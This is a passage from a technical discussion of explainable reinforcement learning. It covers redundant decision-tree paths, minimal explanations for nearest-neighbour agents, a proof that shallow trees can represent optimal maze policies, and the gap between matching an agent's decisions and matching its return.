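Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) pointed out in *On Explaining Decision Trees* that when the path through a tree is read as the explanation for an action, it may include unnecessary conditions. They call a path redundant if some of its conditions can be dropped and the rest still guarantee the result.

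Suppose the submarine in Seaquest follows an invented policy with two reasons to surface. It surfaces if its oxygen is low and the water above is clear, or if it has a diver on board and the surface is near. This tree carries out the policy:

- Is the oxygen low?
  - Yes: is the water above clear?
    - Yes: surface
    - No: is a diver on board?
      - No: stay down
      - Yes: is the surface near?
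        - Yes: surface
        - No: stay down
  - No: is a diver on board?
    - No: stay down
    - Yes: is the surface near?
      - Yes: surface
      - No: stay down

Suppose the oxygen is low, there are enemies above, a diver is on board and the surface is near. The submarine surfaces after four tests. A person reading the path would probably think that low oxygen was part of the reason, but the diver and the nearby surface are enough, because with a full tank the submarine would have taken the other branch and still surfaced.

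Every tree for this policy has a redundant path, whatever order the conditions are in. The first condition belongs to one of the two reasons for surfacing. If it is false, the tree still has to check both conditions of the other reason, so the path contains at least three conditions when two would be enough.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation needed. If the submarine had ten such reasons to surface, a tree that checked them in order could need 20 tests to reach the last one, although two conditions would still be enough to explain the decision. The paper's experiments found redundant conditions even in trees that other methods had optimised or kept small.

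Pruning can remove the useless tests in BASIL's rule lists without changing any action. In the submarine's tree, every test matters in some state, so a program has to find the unnecessary conditions separately for each decision. It can go through the conditions on the path one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the action. Each check is quick for a tree. Finding the smallest possible set of conditions is NP-complete, but a reader rarely needs the smallest set.

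The shortened explanation is technically post-hoc, but Rudin's objection that such explanations may be wrong doesn't apply, because the program has proved that the remaining conditions guarantee the action.

### Explaining a nearest-neighbour choice

AO2 and CEC explain an action by pointing to a stored state. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) argues that this can be impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features, because it isn't clear how much each feature matters. It instead looks for the smallest set of features that guarantees the result and the smallest change to the case that would alter the result.

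The three CartPole states from the discussion of AO2 illustrate such a change. In radians, state U is 0.21 from A and 0.40 from C, so the agent matches it to A and pushes left. If the cart were 0.095 units further right, both distances would be 0.305. Moving it any further right would make C the match and reverse the push, and no smaller change to the state would do this.

This is more informative than seeing A alone because it shows that the push depends on the cart's position, even when the pole's angle and speed stay the same.

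The calculation is easy with two stored states, but AO2's memory for CartPole takes up 680 KB, so a program would also have to rule out hundreds or thousands of other matches. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* finds that some versions of these problems are quick to solve and others are hard, depending on the type of features and the distance measure. AO2 adds up absolute differences and CEC uses straight-line distance, so results for one may not apply to the other.

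General-purpose solvers could still compute the explanations in practice. However, the paper studies ordinary nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare a new case with everything in memory. An explanation of AO2's actions would also have to account for its staged search.

### A proof that shallow trees can solve mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that a shallow decision tree can represent an optimal policy for one kind of maze. The agent moves one step at a time along a grid with box-shaped obstacles and tries to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. With k obstacles in d dimensions, the tree's depth grows no faster than log k + 2^d. Its tests can use weighted sums of the agent's coordinates.

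In two dimensions, the construction begins by extending the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and drawing two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely blocked or completely free.

Inside a free rectangle, the agent can make its horizontal and vertical moves in any order without taking more steps. Mansour and colleagues used this to prove that at least one shortest route always goes from one crossing of the lines to another. The agent therefore only has to choose which corner of its current rectangle to head for.

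The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the possible range of each coordinate. For each corner, it then adds the distance from the agent to the corner and the distance from the corner to the goal, and the agent heads for the corner with the lowest total. For example, if one corner is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the goal, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 8 from the goal, the totals are 15 and 13, so the agent heads for the second corner. A planning algorithm calculates the distances from the corners to the goal before the agent starts.

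With ten obstacles, there are at most 21 lines in each direction. The tree needs up to five tests for each of the two coordinates and three more to compare four corners, so at most 13 in total. With 1,000 obstacles, it needs only about 25.

Kohler and colleagues cite the paper by Mansour and colleagues as an example of work that claims interpretability without evaluating it, since the claim rests on the policy being a tree. The objection is fair, because Mansour and colleagues define a policy's complexity as the depth of its tree and did not test whether readers could understand the trees.

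Depth counts the tests needed for one decision, but the whole tree contains many more. For ten obstacles, the lines can create 22 × 22 = 484 rectangles. The tree needs 483 tests to tell them apart and up to seven more for each rectangle with four corners. The total is about 3,400 tests, not counting separate branches for positions that lie exactly on a line.

Each number in the tree has a clear meaning, unlike the weights in the MountainCar policy that Kohler and colleagues printed. A reader can understand "8 steps from this corner to the goal" and see where the agent is heading. But the number doesn't show the route, so the reader has to solve the maze again to check it.

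The theorem also applies only when someone already knows the whole maze, so it doesn't show that an agent could learn such a tree from experience. The result still holds if moves fail at random with a fixed probability. The 2^d term grows quickly with the number of dimensions, though. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners. For mazes in two or three dimensions, the proof shows that a shallow tree loses no performance, but we still don't know whether people would find the tree readable.

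### From one decision to a whole episode

In a survey, Saulières sorts explanations of reinforcement learning agents by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. Saulières places readable policies in the last group because a reader can derive the reason for each action from the policy. But a sequence of actions also depends on how the environment responds, which the policy usually doesn't describe.

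A readable policy can also omit the purpose of an action. Custode and Iacca's MountainCar tree, for example, gives the conditions for accelerating left, but a reader has to know that the car is in a valley to see why it backs away from the flag. Someone reading a formula for an unfamiliar industrial plant may lack this kind of knowledge.

Judging a policy one decision at a time can also give the wrong idea of how well it performs. Qian and colleagues copied a DQN agent for LunarLander in two ways, as a tree and as a logistic regression, which turns weighted sums into a probability for each action:

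| Copy | States in which it agreed with DQN | Share of DQN's return |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree copied more of the agent's individual decisions than the logistic regression did, but earned less than a quarter as much. As in Bastani and colleagues' corridor example, a few important choices can outweigh many harmless ones. The logistic regression earned more than the agent it copied, so some of the decisions it made differently were probably better.

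A printed policy also gives as much space to a rule that applies at every second step as to one that applies once in a hundred episodes. Qian and colleagues' trees help by showing how many recorded states reached each node. One leaf of the Ms. Pac-Man tree received 76,141 states, and the network had taken action 7 in 99.7% of them. These counts come from running the agent, since the rules alone don't determine which states it will visit.

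Running a simulation of a whole episode and watching it is much easier than working through the policy by hand. Saulières describes *policy summaries*, which show selected states or stretches of play to give an overview of what an agent can do. These work for both neural networks and readable policies, but with a readable policy, someone who notices odd behaviour can also look for the rule that caused it.

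An experiment could measure whether reading an agent's program helps people understand the agent. One group would get the program and recordings of the agent, and another would get only the recordings. Both groups would then predict what the agent does when the task changes, for example when the opponent in Pong stops moving.
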